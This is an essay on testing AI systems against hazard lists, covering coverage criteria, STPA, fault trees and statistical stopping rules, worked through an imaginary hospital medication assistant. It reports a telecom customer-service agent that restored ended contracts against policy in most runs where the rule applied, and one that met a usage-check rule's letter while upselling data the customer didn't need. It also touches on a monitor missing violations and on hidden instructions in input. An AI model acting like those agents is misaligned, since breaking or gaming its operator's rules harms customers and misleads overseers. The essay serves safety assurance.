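# Hazard-driven test adequacy for AI systems

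## Test adequacy, coverage and hazard analysis explained

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what the program should do. Nobody can run every input, so testers need a rule, called a test adequacy criterion, for deciding when they have tested enough. The familiar criteria measure how much of the program's code, or of its range of possible inputs, the tests have reached. A hazard-driven criterion instead uses a list of the dangerous situations a system could get into, and is met when the tests have exercised each one and the protections have held. The idea draws on software testing and safety engineering, which each have their own vocabulary.

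The example throughout is an imaginary system in a hospital. An AI assistant, built on a large language model, drafts medication orders from patients' records and doctors' notes. Conventional software holds any drafted order whose dose exceeds a limit. A nurse reads the orders that pass and approves or rejects them.

### When testing may stop

*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, traces the question of what makes a test thorough to John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart in 1975. Goodenough and Gerhart called a test thorough only if its success implied that the program had no errors. They required that all test sets satisfying a criterion give the same verdict, and that for every error in the program, some satisfying test set can expose it. Researchers soon found that no computable criterion meets both requirements, so they turned to workable approximations,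 which include every criterion discussed below.

Zhu and colleagues define an adequacy criterion as a function C that takes a program p, a specification s and a set of tests t, and returns true or false. If C(p, s, t) is true, testing may stop. A second version returns a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of the program's statements that the tests have run. This version also becomes a stopping rule if it is given a threshold, such as 0.8. The notion has hardly changed since, and *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) still treats adequacy as a rule for deciding when and where to stop. Zhu and colleagues admit that, in practice, testing commonly stops when the money or the time runs out.

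Pezzè and Young (2007) describe a criterion as a set of test obligations, which a test suite satisfies when at least one test covers each obligation and all the tests pass. Zhu and colleagues insist that someone must check the outputs, but their measure of adequacy does not depend on whether the tests pass. This difference is large for the hospital. Under Zhu and colleagues' definition, a tester could give the dose check a hundred overdoses, see it accept all of them, and still have an adequate test set.

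### Structural coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of a program's internal structure the tests have activated. The hospital's dose check, for example, contains a rule that holds an order if the dose is above the limit or if the record lacks the patient's weight.

Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once, and here a single order with an excessive dose is enough. Branch coverage (called decision coverage in aviation) requires the tests to make each decision come out both true and false, so the tester adds an ordinary order that passes. Both orders can be for patients with a recorded weight, so the tests could reach full coverage on both measures even if the programmer forgot the clause about missing weights.

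Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes that gap by requiring tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The tester adds a third order with a normal dose and no recorded weight. This order differs from the ordinary one only in the missing weight, so if the software holds it, the weight clause must be there and working.

MC/DC is a compromise with the ideal of testing every combination of conditions, as Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*. Testing every combination takes 2ⁿ tests for n inputs, while MC/DC needs a minimum of n + 1. For the dose rule, this saves only one test, three instead of four. But the tutorial reports that in the software of five airborne systems, 42 logical expressions had 16 or more conditions, and two had between 36 and 76. For an expression with 36 independent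 inputs, MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests, while testing all of the roughly 69 billion combinations would take nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second.

Hayhurst and colleagues insist that coverage is a measure, not a way of writing tests. Engineers first derive tests from the requirements, then check which parts of the code those tests never reached, since unreached code may do something nobody asked for. Tests written from the code cannot reveal a requirement that the programmers never implemented. If nobody at the hospital thought about kidney function, no line of the dose check deals with it, and the tests can still reach 100% coverage. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues point out more generally in *Input Space Coverage Matters* that even full structural coverage may miss faults.

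NIST, the US standards institute, notes that a neural network's behavior comes from connections formed out of large volumes of data, and hardly at all from the decisions and logic that MC/DC, branch and statement coverage measure. The program that runs an AI assistant's language model is mostly repeated arithmetic, and almost any prompt will execute nearly all of it. Full statement coverage is therefore easy to reach with one prompt and gives the tester almost no information. Researchers have proposed substitutes, and the best known is neuron coverage. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the proportion of a network's neurons that the tests activate. Experiments are needed to determine whether a higher proportion makes for better tests.

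### Input-space coverage

The other family of criteria does not depend on the program's internals. Input-space coverage measures how much of the range of possible inputs, or of possible combinations of input features, the tests have sampled.

The simplest method is to partition the inputs into classes and test at least one member of each. For the dose check, the classes might be doses below, at and above the limit, and orders for patients with no recorded weight. The method assumes that the system behaves the same way on all members of a class, so one can stand for the rest. Testers call this assumption the uniformity hypothesis. An engineer can read the dose check's code and confirm that 10 mg and 11 mg take the same path, but there is no comparable way to confirm that the assistant drafts the same order when a doctor writes "kidneys poor" instead of "renal impairment".

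Some failures appear only when features occur together. The assistant might handle children well and kidney disease well, but make mistakes with a child who has kidney disease. So testers also count combinations of features, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With 20 yes/no conditions per patient (child or adult, pregnant or not, and so on), there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. A pharmacist who judged one drafted order for each, at one a minute, day and night, would need about two years.

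Pairwise testing cuts this down. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, by Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, defines it as requiring at least one test for each possible pair of values. Twenty yes/no conditions form 190 pairs, each with four combinations of values, so there are 760 combinations to cover. Each test covers 190 of them, and eight well-chosen tests are enough to cover all 760. The same idea extends to triples and larger groups, under the name t-way testing. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, adds measures of how many such combinations an existing test set covers, whatever its original purpose.

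The case for testing only small combinations of input values is empirical. In one web server, according to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, a single value triggered roughly 40% of the failures, two interacting values triggered another 30%, and three or fewer accounted for almost 90%. A testing company's magazine is a weak source, and a web server differs greatly from a language model. Some researchers nonetheless favor the approach for AI. In *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018) have experts propose the conditions a self-driving car may meet, give them weights, and measure how many of their combinations the test data contain. Kuhn, Kacker and Raunak, of NIST, hold that any measure of adequacy for autonomous systems must consider combinations and sequences of inputs.

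All of this requires someone to choose a list of features, though. The 20 conditions above leave out the wording of the doctor's note, a lab report pasted in twice, and an instruction hidden in a scanned letter. Without such a list, the tester has only the raw input to work with. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary holds 50,000 tokens and a prompt is 1,000 tokens long, there are 50,000 to the power 1,000 possible prompts, or about 10 to the power 4,700. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10 to the power 1,000 prompts. Even a trillion tests would cover almost none of that space.

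Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, in *Input Distribution Coverage*, trace the problem to neural networks' lack of an input specification, which conventional software usually has. They train a second network to compress the inputs into a few numbers, then measure coverage over those numbers. This makes the problem finite, but it relies on the compression keeping whatever distinguishes a safe input from a dangerous one.

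### Losses, hazards and the hazard list

Hazard analysis starts with the harm. The definitions here follow Leveson and Thomas's (2018) handbook on STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method for finding hazards by examining how each control action in a system could be unsafe.

A loss is an outcome that the people with a stake in the system will not accept, such as a death or a leak of private data. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas separate the two because engineers control only the hazard. The operators of a nuclear plant have some control over a release of radioactive material (the hazard), but none over whether the wind is blowing toward a city.

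A causal scenario is one identified way a hazard can come about. A mitigation is a design feature, check or procedure meant to prevent the hazard or limit its harm. A hazard list, or hazard log, records both. In US military practice, according to a briefing from NDIA, a defense industry association, the log includes the hazards, the mishaps they could cause, the assessed risks, the mitigations considered and chosen, the current status of each hazard, and verification that the risk was reduced.

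Safety engineers define "hazard" in different ways. The US military standard MIL-STD-882E, as quoted in SEBoK's *System Safety*, defines it as "a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event" resulting in death, injury or damage. A leaking brake line fits that definition. In STPA, the leak is a cause, and the hazard is that the vehicle gets too close to something. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts with more than seven to ten hazards to group them. A list in the older style can be much longer because it includes causes, so a company that reports 300 hazards has not necessarily searched more thoroughly than one that reports eight.

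### The hospital assistant in four steps of STPA

STPA starts with the losses and hazards. For the hospital, two losses will do: a patient dies or suffers injury (L-1), and private medical information gets out (L-2). Four hazards lead to them:

- H-1: An overdose order reaches the patient (L-1).
- H-2: A patient goes without a drug that they need (L-1).
- H-3: A patient receives a drug that clashes with an allergy or with another medicine (L-1).
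- H-4: Information from a patient's record reaches someone with no right to see it (L-2).

None of these mentions the assistant, the dose check or the nurse, because naming a component this early tends to narrow the search for causes. H-1 does not always lead to injury. A double dose that would kill an infant may not harm a healthy adult, but analysts using STPA assume the worst case, which here is that the patient is an infant.

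Next the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs whom and what information comes back. The hospital's medication committee is at the top. It sets dose limits and procedures and receives incident reports. Below it, the nurse approves or rejects orders. The assistant drafts the orders from the record and the notes, and the dose check can hold them. The patient is at the bottom, and information about the patient's condition goes back up through the record. Drawing the diagram can expose a flaw before any further analysis. For example, the nurse's screen might display "dose checked" but not the weight that the check used, in which case the nurse has the authority to stop an overdose but lacks information needed to recognize one.

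In the third step, the analyst asks how each control action could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four ways: the action is missing when needed, occurs when it should not, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasts too long or stops too soon. The table leaves out the last because it applies only to actions with a duration, such as running an infusion pump.

| | Assistant drafts an order | Nurse approves an order |
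|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | No draft for an antibiotic that a patient with sepsis needs (H-2) | A correct, urgent order sits unapproved (H-2) |
| Occurs when it should not | A draft contains too much morphine for a small child (H-1) | The nurse approves a dose too high for a patient with failing kidneys (H-1) |
| Wrong time or order | A draft precedes the lab result that would have changed it (H-1, H-3) | The nurse approves a replacement order before canceling the original, so the patient gets both (H-1) |

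Every entry names a context, because approving orders is the nurse's job and is dangerous only in some circumstances. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete. The claim covers only the ways an action can go wrong, so the analyst still has to think of the actions and the contexts.

The fourth step looks for loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action would happen or why a safe one would fail to take effect. Three examples for H-1:

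1. A clerk types a child's weight in pounds into a field meant for kilograms. The child weighs 20 kg and the record reads 44. The assistant drafts 2.2 times the right dose, and the dose check, which calculates its limit from the same record, passes it.
2. The committee has set only an adult maximum for a certain drug. The assistant drafts an adult dose for a child, the check correctly finds it below the maximum, and the nurse takes "dose checked" to mean that the dose suits this patient.
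3. The nurse rejects an overdose, but the dispensing cabinet has already received an earlier copy of the order and never gets the cancellation.

The second scenario is the type STPA's inventors care most about. The check worked as specified, and the nurse had reason to rely on it. Leveson and Thomas give a real example with lower stakes. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the ferry's movement triggered the devices as designed, and the whole ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

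Each scenario also suggests a test. For the first, a tester enters a child's weight in pounds and checks whether anything between the record and the patient stops the order. If the hospital adds a mitigation, such as a warning when a weight is implausible for the patient's age, the tester repeats the test and records the result beside H-1 in the hazard list.

### A fault tree for an overdose

Fault trees are older. A fault tree works backwards from one unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it, joining them with two main kinds of gate. The event above an AND gate happens only if everything below it happens. Above an OR gate, any one of the events below is enough. Here is a small tree for H-1:

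- **An overdose order reaches the patient** (AND: all three of the following)
  - The assistant drafts an overdose (OR: either of the following)
    - W: the record shows too high a weight
    - M: the assistant misplaces a decimal point
  - The dose check lets the order through (OR: either of the following)
    - W: the record shows too high a weight
    - S: the check is out of service
  - N: the nurse approves the order without noticing

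The hospital has three layers of protection, but two failures can be enough to defeat them all. If AND is written as multiplication and OR as addition, the top event is (W + M) × (W + S) × N. W appears in both brackets, so it satisfies both at once, and the expression reduces to W × N + M × S × N. The two terms correspond to the minimal cut sets {W, N} and {M, S, N}. Each is a combination of failures that causes the event, but would not if any one of them were removed. In the first set, a single wrong weight defeats two layers and leaves the nurse as the only protection.

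If the nurse also judges the dose by the weight on record, W belongs in the third branch too, and the minimal combinations become {W} and {M, S, N}. A single typing error is now enough. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recommends looking for these one-event combinations because they are often a system's weak points.

Analysts can also assign probabilities to the failures in a tree. Suppose that W and M each occur in one order out of 1,000, that the check is down 1% of the time, and that the nurse misses one overdose in ten. The first version of the tree then gives one overdose in 10,000 orders from {W, N} and one in a million from {M, S, N}, so the hospital should fix the weight field first. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the failures are independent and that each has a stable probability. Leveson and Thomas deny the second assumption for software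 and for people. A nurse who has seen "dose checked" on 500 correct orders in a row probably misses overdoses at a different rate from a nurse who has just caught one.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison so far, STPA has found all the causal scenarios that fault trees and other older methods found, and many more. Both are advocates of STPA, and they refer readers to STPA workshops for details. STPA tends to find unsafe interactions between parts, including people, that all work as designed. However, it does not separate likely scenarios from unlikely ones, and its control diagrams usually leave out purely physical relations, such as a fire spreading between neighboring components. A fault tree shows how separate failures combine and where they share a cause, but it contains only the faults the analyst thought realistic and tends to miss accidents in which nothing failed.

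## The hazard-driven criterion and where it leaves the completeness problem

The hazard-driven criterion replaces the specification in Zhu and colleagues' definition of adequacy with a list of hazards. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose something close to it for self-driving cars, drones and other machines that rely on learned models. They want testers to define adequacy relative to a system's specifications and hazards, and to check whether the tests have exercised known failure modes, hazardous interactions and combinations of conditions that lead to unacceptable outcomes. They give no formula, but a stopping rule needs one because "exercised" can mean anything from one run to a thousand.

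### The criterion

Call the hazard list H, and write C(h) for the causal scenarios recorded under a hazard h. For each scenario c, testers run trials in which c occurs and count how often the mitigation fails. From that count they calculate U(c), an upper confidence limit on the failure rate, which is roughly the highest rate that the results leave plausible. The tests are adequate when:

> for every h in H and every c in C(h), U(c) ≤ ε(c), with all of these limits holding together at confidence 1 − δ.

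Here ε(c) is the highest failure rate the stakeholders will accept in scenario c, and δ is the accepted risk that at least one of the limits is wrong. A scenario with no trials has U(c) = 1, so testing must continue while any scenario is untested. The team should choose ε and δ before the first trial, because afterwards it could pick values that the results already meet.

Many hazard logs are kept to a weaker rule. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, separates a "suite contract" from a "risk contract". A suite contract requires at least k trials in which a requirement applied, with no violations. A risk contract limits the probability of a violation in use, at a stated confidence and for a named distribution of cases. An entry that reads "tested, passed" is usually a suite contract with k = 1. Huang warns that such a contract records a test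 result but does not establish compliance.

### What counts as exercised

A trial tests a scenario only if the scenario occurs in it. Huang examined 456 published runs of an AI agent handling customer service for a telecom company (114 tasks, four attempts at each) against 20 rules from the company's policy. One rule forbids the agent to restore a phone line after it has read that the line's contract has ended. The agent broke this rule in 30 runs (6.6%), but the situation came up in only 32, so the agent broke the rule in 94% of the runs where it applied.

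*Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) draws a related distinction for simulated tests of autonomous robots. A tester can check before a run that the map contains a truck and a certain type of junction, but can see only during the run whether the robot met the truck at that junction. In the hospital, entering a child's weight in pounds tests nothing if the drug's dose does not depend on weight. The trial must also last long enough. If the dispensing cabinet releases a canceled order two hours later, a test that ends when the nurse clicks "reject" will pass.

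Layers of protection complicate this. If a three-year-old's weight is recorded as 44 kg, the assistant might notice that the weight is implausible and draft nothing. The patient is safe, but the trial hasn't tested the dose check or the nurse. To test the dose check, the tester has to bypass the assistant and submit an overdose directly.

### What counts as mitigated

Engineers sometimes call a hazard mitigated when a requirement forbids it. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017), which sets out standard argument structures for fault trees, STPA and other methods, describes STPA's safety constraints as mitigating hazards "at specification level". Specifying a constraint is necessary, but the criterion also requires the built system to satisfy it.

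If a rule is poorly worded, an agent can follow it and still do what the rule was presumably meant to prevent. One of the telecom rules requires the agent to check a customer's data usage before selling more data, and Huang found no violation in the 181 runs where it applied. In one of those runs, however, the agent checked twice, saw that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told the customer that plenty was left, and then charged $2 for another gigabyte. A trial should therefore pass only if the hazard itself did not occur. For H-1, that means no overdose order reached the patient, regardless of any warnings on the nurse's screen.

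### Hazards designed out

Suppose the hospital connects its scales to the record and removes the field in which clerks typed weights. Nobody can now trigger the pounds-for-kilograms scenario, so U(c) stays at 1 for lack of trials and the criterion as written can never be met. It needs an exception that allows a proof or an inspection to replace the trials when the design makes a scenario impossible.

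Huang illustrates the scope of such a guarantee with a gate, a piece of software that examines each action the agent proposes and executes it only if it breaks no rule. When the telecom records are replayed through a gate for the ended-contract rule, the gate blocks all 30 forbidden restorations. If every relevant action passes through the gate, and the facts it checks are still current when the action executes, the system cannot break the rule and there is no failure rate to estimate. The hazard list should keep the entry and record both conditions, so that an engineer who later adds a second route to the database knows that the guarantee depended on there being only one.

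A gate can only block actions, such as an overdose. H-2 still needs trials because a gate cannot produce the antibiotic order that the assistant failed to draft.

### Models that change

Huang defines the system under assessment as the model together with its prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment, and a change to any of them may change the system's behavior. U(c) describes one such configuration. If the vendor retrains the hospital's language model, the trials that relied on the assistant's judgment no longer count, but those that fed overdoses straight into the dose check remain valid because the dose check's software hasn't changed. Mitigations in conventional software therefore need less retesting.

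The hospital may not know that the model has changed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications depend on a model that another company can update without notice. After an update, it recommends an argument that includes showing "no statistically significant degradation" on safety benchmarks. This is a weak test when there are few trials. If the old version failed once in 100 trials and the new one fails four times in another 100, the difference is not statistically significant, although the true failure rate may have quadrupled. Recalculating U(c) for the new version and comparing it with the original ε(c) avoids this problem.

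Repeating the old trials is also not enough if the change has created new scenarios. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, observes that most accidents follow a change, planned or unplanned, in the assumptions on which a design's safety depended. She wants analysts to identify those assumptions during the hazard analysis and monitor them afterwards. "The assistant never sees scanned letters" is one such assumption, and an update that lets the model read images would make it false.

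### Twenty scenarios and 12,000 trials

Suppose the hospital lists 20 causal scenarios under its four hazards and accepts a failure rate of 1% in each. If a mitigation fails with probability p whenever its scenario occurs, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the testers reject every value of p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The limit is then

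U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which for n = 300 is 0.99%. A single failure among the 300 trials would raise it to about 1.6%.

When this is done for 20 scenarios, each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 limits are right could be as low as 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The simplest way to get 95% confidence in all 20 is to divide the permitted error equally, which gives each scenario 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. The formula becomes U = 1 − 0.0025^(1/n), and U falls below 1% after about 600 clean trials per scenario. Huang combines bounds by the same method. It adds up the chances of error, so it works whether or not the scenarios are related.

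| Accepted failure rate | Trials for one scenario alone | Trials per scenario, all 20 jointly | Total trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 600 | 12,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,000 | 120,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 60,000 | 1.2 million |

The accepted rate affects the work per scenario far more than joint confidence, which only doubles it. A pharmacist who judges one trial a minute would finish 12,000 trials in 200 hours, but 1.2 million would take about ten years of full-time work. Alexander and colleagues cite a similar limit for conventional software, where testing alone cannot support a claim of fewer than one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours.

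These are failure rates within a scenario, but a hospital will want to know how many patients are at risk. If each of the 20 scenarios arises in one order out of 10,000, the limits together allow one failure in 50,000 orders. A hospital that handles 1,000 orders a day could then see a failure every 50 days. The figure of one in 10,000 has to come from the hospital's records, because the testers created the scenarios on purpose and the trials therefore can't show how often they arise.

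The arithmetic also assumes independent trials. In the telecom runs, the agent never broke the rule against making more than one call per message. Treating all 456 runs as independent gives an upper limit of 0.66%. But the runs are four attempts at each of 114 tasks, so Huang considers the limit for 114 trials, 2.6%, sounder. If the hospital's testers take 30 patient records and reword each one ten times, they have 300 trials. But if the rewording makes no difference to the model, these count as only 30 independent trials, and the limit is 9.5%.

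### Three places where the list can fall short

The hospital's hazard list has no entry for ordering a drug for the wrong patient. Two patients are called Garcia, and the assistant copies one man's blood-pressure tablets onto the other's order as well. The dose is normal and the drug doesn't clash with anything, but the second Mr. Garcia takes it, faints and breaks his hip. H-1 covers overdoses, H-2 missing drugs, H-3 clashes and H-4 leaks of information, so no listed hazard has occurred. A system that makes this mistake every week could therefore pass all 12,000 trials.

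No number of additional trials on the listed scenarios would help. Huang proves a version of this for agents, showing that a limit on the failures one check detects implies no limit on violations in general, unless someone also measures the violations the check misses. In the telecom runs, for example, the benchmark's own scoring, which looks at outcomes, marked 231 runs as failures but scored 22 of the 30 forbidden restorations as successes. A monitor that Huang then trained on the benchmark's verdicts detected 161 of the 231 failures and none of the 30 forbidden restorations.

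An analysis can also miss causes of a hazard that is on the list. H-1 is listed, but nobody recorded that the pharmacy might switch to a supplier whose syrup is twice as strong, making 5 ml a double dose. Everett and Dezfuli (2018) report in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that early in the Space Shuttle program, the official risk model contained only a small fraction of the risk that flights eventually revealed. Such models add up the probabilities of known accident sequences, so an unknown cause adds nothing to the total.

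Everett and Dezfuli propose adding a branch for unknown causes to the fault tree. If known causes give a failure probability of 10% and experience with similar systems suggests 30% overall, the unknown branch gets (0.3 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or about 22%. This method requires an estimate of the overall failure probability. For rockets, they can cite a failure rate that has historically bottomed out at around one launch in 200, so a new design is unlikely to do better than one in 500. A hospital with the first assistant of its kind has no such history. They reply that anyone who suspects unknown causes must already hold some belief about the total. That may be so, but if the belief is vague, the estimate for the unknown branch will be too. Comparing lists made by independent teams is another way to estimate what is missing.

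The last gap remains even when the hazard and its cause are both on the list. The pounds-for-kilograms scenario covers every child, every drug dosed by weight and every way a doctor might phrase a note. With ten age bands, 50 drugs and 20 styles of note, there are 10,000 combinations, and 600 trials reach at most 6% of them. Testers therefore face the problem of input-space coverage again within a single scenario. They must also rely on the uniformity hypothesis again, assuming that the system treats the combinations they skipped like those they tried.

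Random sampling weakens that assumption. If the testers draw their 600 cases at random from those in which the scenario will arise in practice, U(c) is a valid limit on the average failure rate, however unevenly the system behaves. But the average can hide failures concentrated in a few cases. If a drug accounts for one case in 200, the system could fail on it every time and add only 0.5 percentage points to the average. Zheng and colleagues recommend deliberately testing near boundaries, such as the edge of a safe operating range or the point where a system switches from normal to degraded operation. This is a good way to find failures, but a sample chosen for difficulty doesn't estimate the failure rate in practice, so testers need to keep the two sets of trials separate.

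The problem inside a scenario is still much smaller than the original one. Ten thousand combinations is a lot for a pharmacist, but it is tiny compared with the 10¹⁰⁰⁰ sensible prompts the assistant might receive.

### Situations that nobody specified

Alexander and colleagues argue that coverage is unavoidable, because anyone who calls a set of tests adequate is claiming that the system has faced an adequate range of situations. They think it is better to measure that range than to leave it implicit. They imagine a delivery robot that swerves off an icy road to avoid a crash. The robot predicts that the grass will provide grip, but the grass is covered in snow, and the robot slides toward a group of children. If no requirement mentions snow, tests based on the requirements will not include it. They write that "we know what harm looks like" but do not know all the paths that lead to it.

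Their alternative, situation coverage, lists the parts of situations and combines them. In their example, a self-driving car can meet 15 shapes of junction and four types of road user (car, bicycle, truck and pedestrian). Testing every type at every shape means covering 15 × 4 = 60 combinations. The car might ignore how widely a truck swings its back wheels when it turns. Testers must include trucks at junctions to cover the combinations, but this fault appears only when the two vehicles approach from particular directions. Alexander and colleagues admit that a team could cover all 60 combinations without running such a case.

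The first part of their argument is right, and the unrepresentative tests described above are an example. Every scenario in a hazard-driven criterion contains a claim about situations. But situation coverage also depends on a list. Someone has to include snow among the types of terrain, and a team that forgot snow in the requirements might forget it again. Alexander and colleagues answer that analysts are less likely to repeat the designers' mistakes because listing terrain is such an indirect way of writing tests. Their answer is plausible, since a person can list snow without thinking of an accident, but they offer no data.

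They also concede that tests based on a safety analysis are "a strong rival", but they object that such analysis is mostly manual work on paper and does not scale to complex combinations of events. They say the comparison is very hard to settle convincingly because developers rarely share data on which faults escaped which tests.

The two approaches can be combined. Alexander and colleagues judge each run against high-level safety requirements, such as not touching a person above a certain speed. The hospital could similarly generate thousands of varied patients and notes, without targeting any particular scenario, and check every outcome against H-1 to H-4. These runs can expose a cause that nobody listed, such as the double-strength syrup, if the simulation includes the pharmacy's stock. They would not expose the Garcia error, because nobody would be checking for it.

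### Complete relative to a vocabulary

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, thinks engineers give up on completeness too easily. In *Ontological Analysis*, Ladkin (2005) asks two questions: have you thought of everything, and if so, how do you know? In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2016) called it odd that people say completeness is impossible. He advises analysts to state an objective criterion of relative completeness, show that they have found every hazard that meets it, and then ask what phenomena the criterion leaves out.

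His method for this is Ontological Hazard Analysis. Analysts first declare a vocabulary (an ontology) of all the system's objects, their properties and the relations between them. The vocabulary must be small enough for engineers to consider every distinct statement it allows and agree which are safety requirements. The analysts then add detail in small steps, defining each old term in the new vocabulary and checking that the original requirements still hold. If each step is sound, doubts about completeness concern only the first and simplest description.

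Applied to the hospital, this works surprisingly well. Take two statements: the doctor's notes call for drug D for patient P, and patient P receives drug D. Each is either true or false, so there are four combinations:

- Called for and received: what should happen.
- Called for and not received: H-2.
- Not called for and not received: harmless.
- Not called for and received: the Garcia error, missing from the list.

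A clerk with no medical training could find the gap by filling in the combinations. But the vocabulary has no word for pregnancy, so combining its terms won't identify a drug that is safe for the patient but dangerous to the fetus.

Stuphorn, Sieker and Ladkin, in *Dependable Risk Analysis for Systems with E/E/PE Components*, apply the method to an industrial example, the network that connects a car's electronic parts. Their first vocabulary had 14 elements: three objects, ten properties and one relation. They paired each element with 13 guide words from HAZOP, an older method that prompts analysts with words such as "more", "late" and "reverse", which gave 182 possible deviations. Of these, 59 made sense, and the first vocabulary could express only 32.2% of those 59. Two rounds of additions brought the vocabulary to 54 elements and raised the share to 84.25%, then to 95.03%.

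Those percentages measure the share of the analysts' findings that the vocabulary could describe. The denominator excludes any hazard that no guide word suggested, so even a high percentage does not show that the analysts found every hazard. The low first figure was still useful because it showed the team that its description of the system was too thin, early enough to fix it.

Ladkin also recalls a case in which Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, used formal analysis to show that the hazard analysis of an example in one of Nancy Leveson's books was incomplete. Ladkin's colleague Jan Sanders then applied Ontological Hazard Analysis to the same example and found features that Jackson's analysis had missed. The case supports Ladkin's method but also shows its limits, since another analysis might find features that Sanders missed.

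Bennett (2016), replying to Ladkin in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, wrote that completeness may be hard to prove mathematically, but that engineers need only use their best efforts. Unlike this standard of conduct, relative completeness is a property of the list itself that an outsider can check.

How much relative completeness helps depends on the system. Patients, drugs and orders make a small vocabulary, so it can help a great deal with missing hazards. It helps much less with missing causes inside the assistant, because doctors' notes are free text and no finite set of properties describes everything in them that might mislead a language model.

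### Starting from the losses

Defenders of STPA can also answer the completeness worry by starting from losses. If every hazard leads to a loss, and the losses are few and settled, the search works down from a closed list. A hospital's staff could never agree on a list of everything that might go wrong, but they can agree that patients must not die or be injured and that records must not leak. Thomas (2020), in *STPA intro*, rejects "brute force" as a response to complexity and recommends starting at a high level of abstraction and adding detail step by step. Leveson and Thomas go further and write that because STPA includes software and human operators, it covers "all potential causal factors in losses".

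The losses at the top of the list depend on who counts as a stakeholder, so the list can be incomplete. The hospital's two losses omit opioid theft, which the police would probably have included. For the most advanced AI systems, there is a more basic disagreement about what counts as a hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which compares AI safety cases with those in older industries, notes that people commonly treat a wrongly specified goal as a hazard, and asks whether it is one only when the system is also superintelligent and scheming.

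Agreement on the losses would still not ensure completeness. The Garcia error leads to L-1, an injured patient, which was on the list from the start. The error was missed in the step from losses to hazards, and a short list of losses does not make that step exhaustive. The claim about causal factors has a similar weakness. An analysis that includes software and people can represent causes of those kinds, but the analysts still have to think of each one. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) makes a more cautious claim. It describes "have we thought of everything?" as a common concern in hazard analysis, and presents STPA's guide phrases and its own additional prompts as ways to increase confidence.

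*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that without a systematic method, nobody can be highly certain of having found every significant risk. This is a persuasive case that a method is necessary, but it doesn't establish that having one is sufficient. The paper also recommends applying STPA in stages, beginning with the worst losses. It cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and identified defects in a service. The analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if they had done it at the outset. Working in stages is sensible when time is short, but it leaves the analysis deliberately incomplete until the last stage. A team that stops testing partway should say which losses it has not yet analyzed.

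Starting from losses helps testers find hazards in order of severity, which sampling prompts at random does not. An analyst who works down from "a patient dies" is likely to find the most serious hazards early, and the ones that remain are more likely to be minor.

### Finding hazards by testing

Lee and colleagues write that traditional safety cases rely on listing every hazard before operation. They consider this infeasible for AI systems because developers discover a model's capabilities after training it, and some risks become visible only in tests that resemble real use.

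They propose a "discovery-driven evaluation pattern", a standard form of argument that assumes the list will grow. Its main claim is that the system is safe for certain tasks, in a stated context and under stated controls. To support this claim, the team argues that the controls (such as isolation and rate limits) confine the system, explains each discovered risk and why its mitigation works, and argues statistically that the risk after mitigation is below a threshold. The team also documents its continuing search for new risks as part of the evidence.

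The contrast with older industries is overdrawn, because engineers have always worked with incomplete lists of hazards. The Space Shuttle's risk model, for example, left out a great deal. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, give a better reason to think that AI is different. Unlike a pump, an AI system pursuing a goal can discover and exploit routes to failure that its designers never considered. Their framework still guides the search for hazards with a fixed taxonomy of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, which amounts to relative completeness.

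The discovery-driven pattern has no stopping rule, so a team can document a continuing search whether it has searched for a day or a year. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) offers a way to measure progress on benchmarks of AI agents that use tools. For each unsafe case in a benchmark, a language model writes a safety rule specific enough to prevent that behavior when added to the agent's instructions. A second program then generates new test cases. If the agent still behaves unsafely with all the rules in place, the benchmark did not cover that kind of failure. Plotting the uncovered share against the number of generated cases gives a coverage curve. The paper does not claim absolute completeness, because the space of unsafe interactions is unbounded. Its curves keep rising in the environments it tests, which means that a longer search keeps finding failures the benchmarks leave out.

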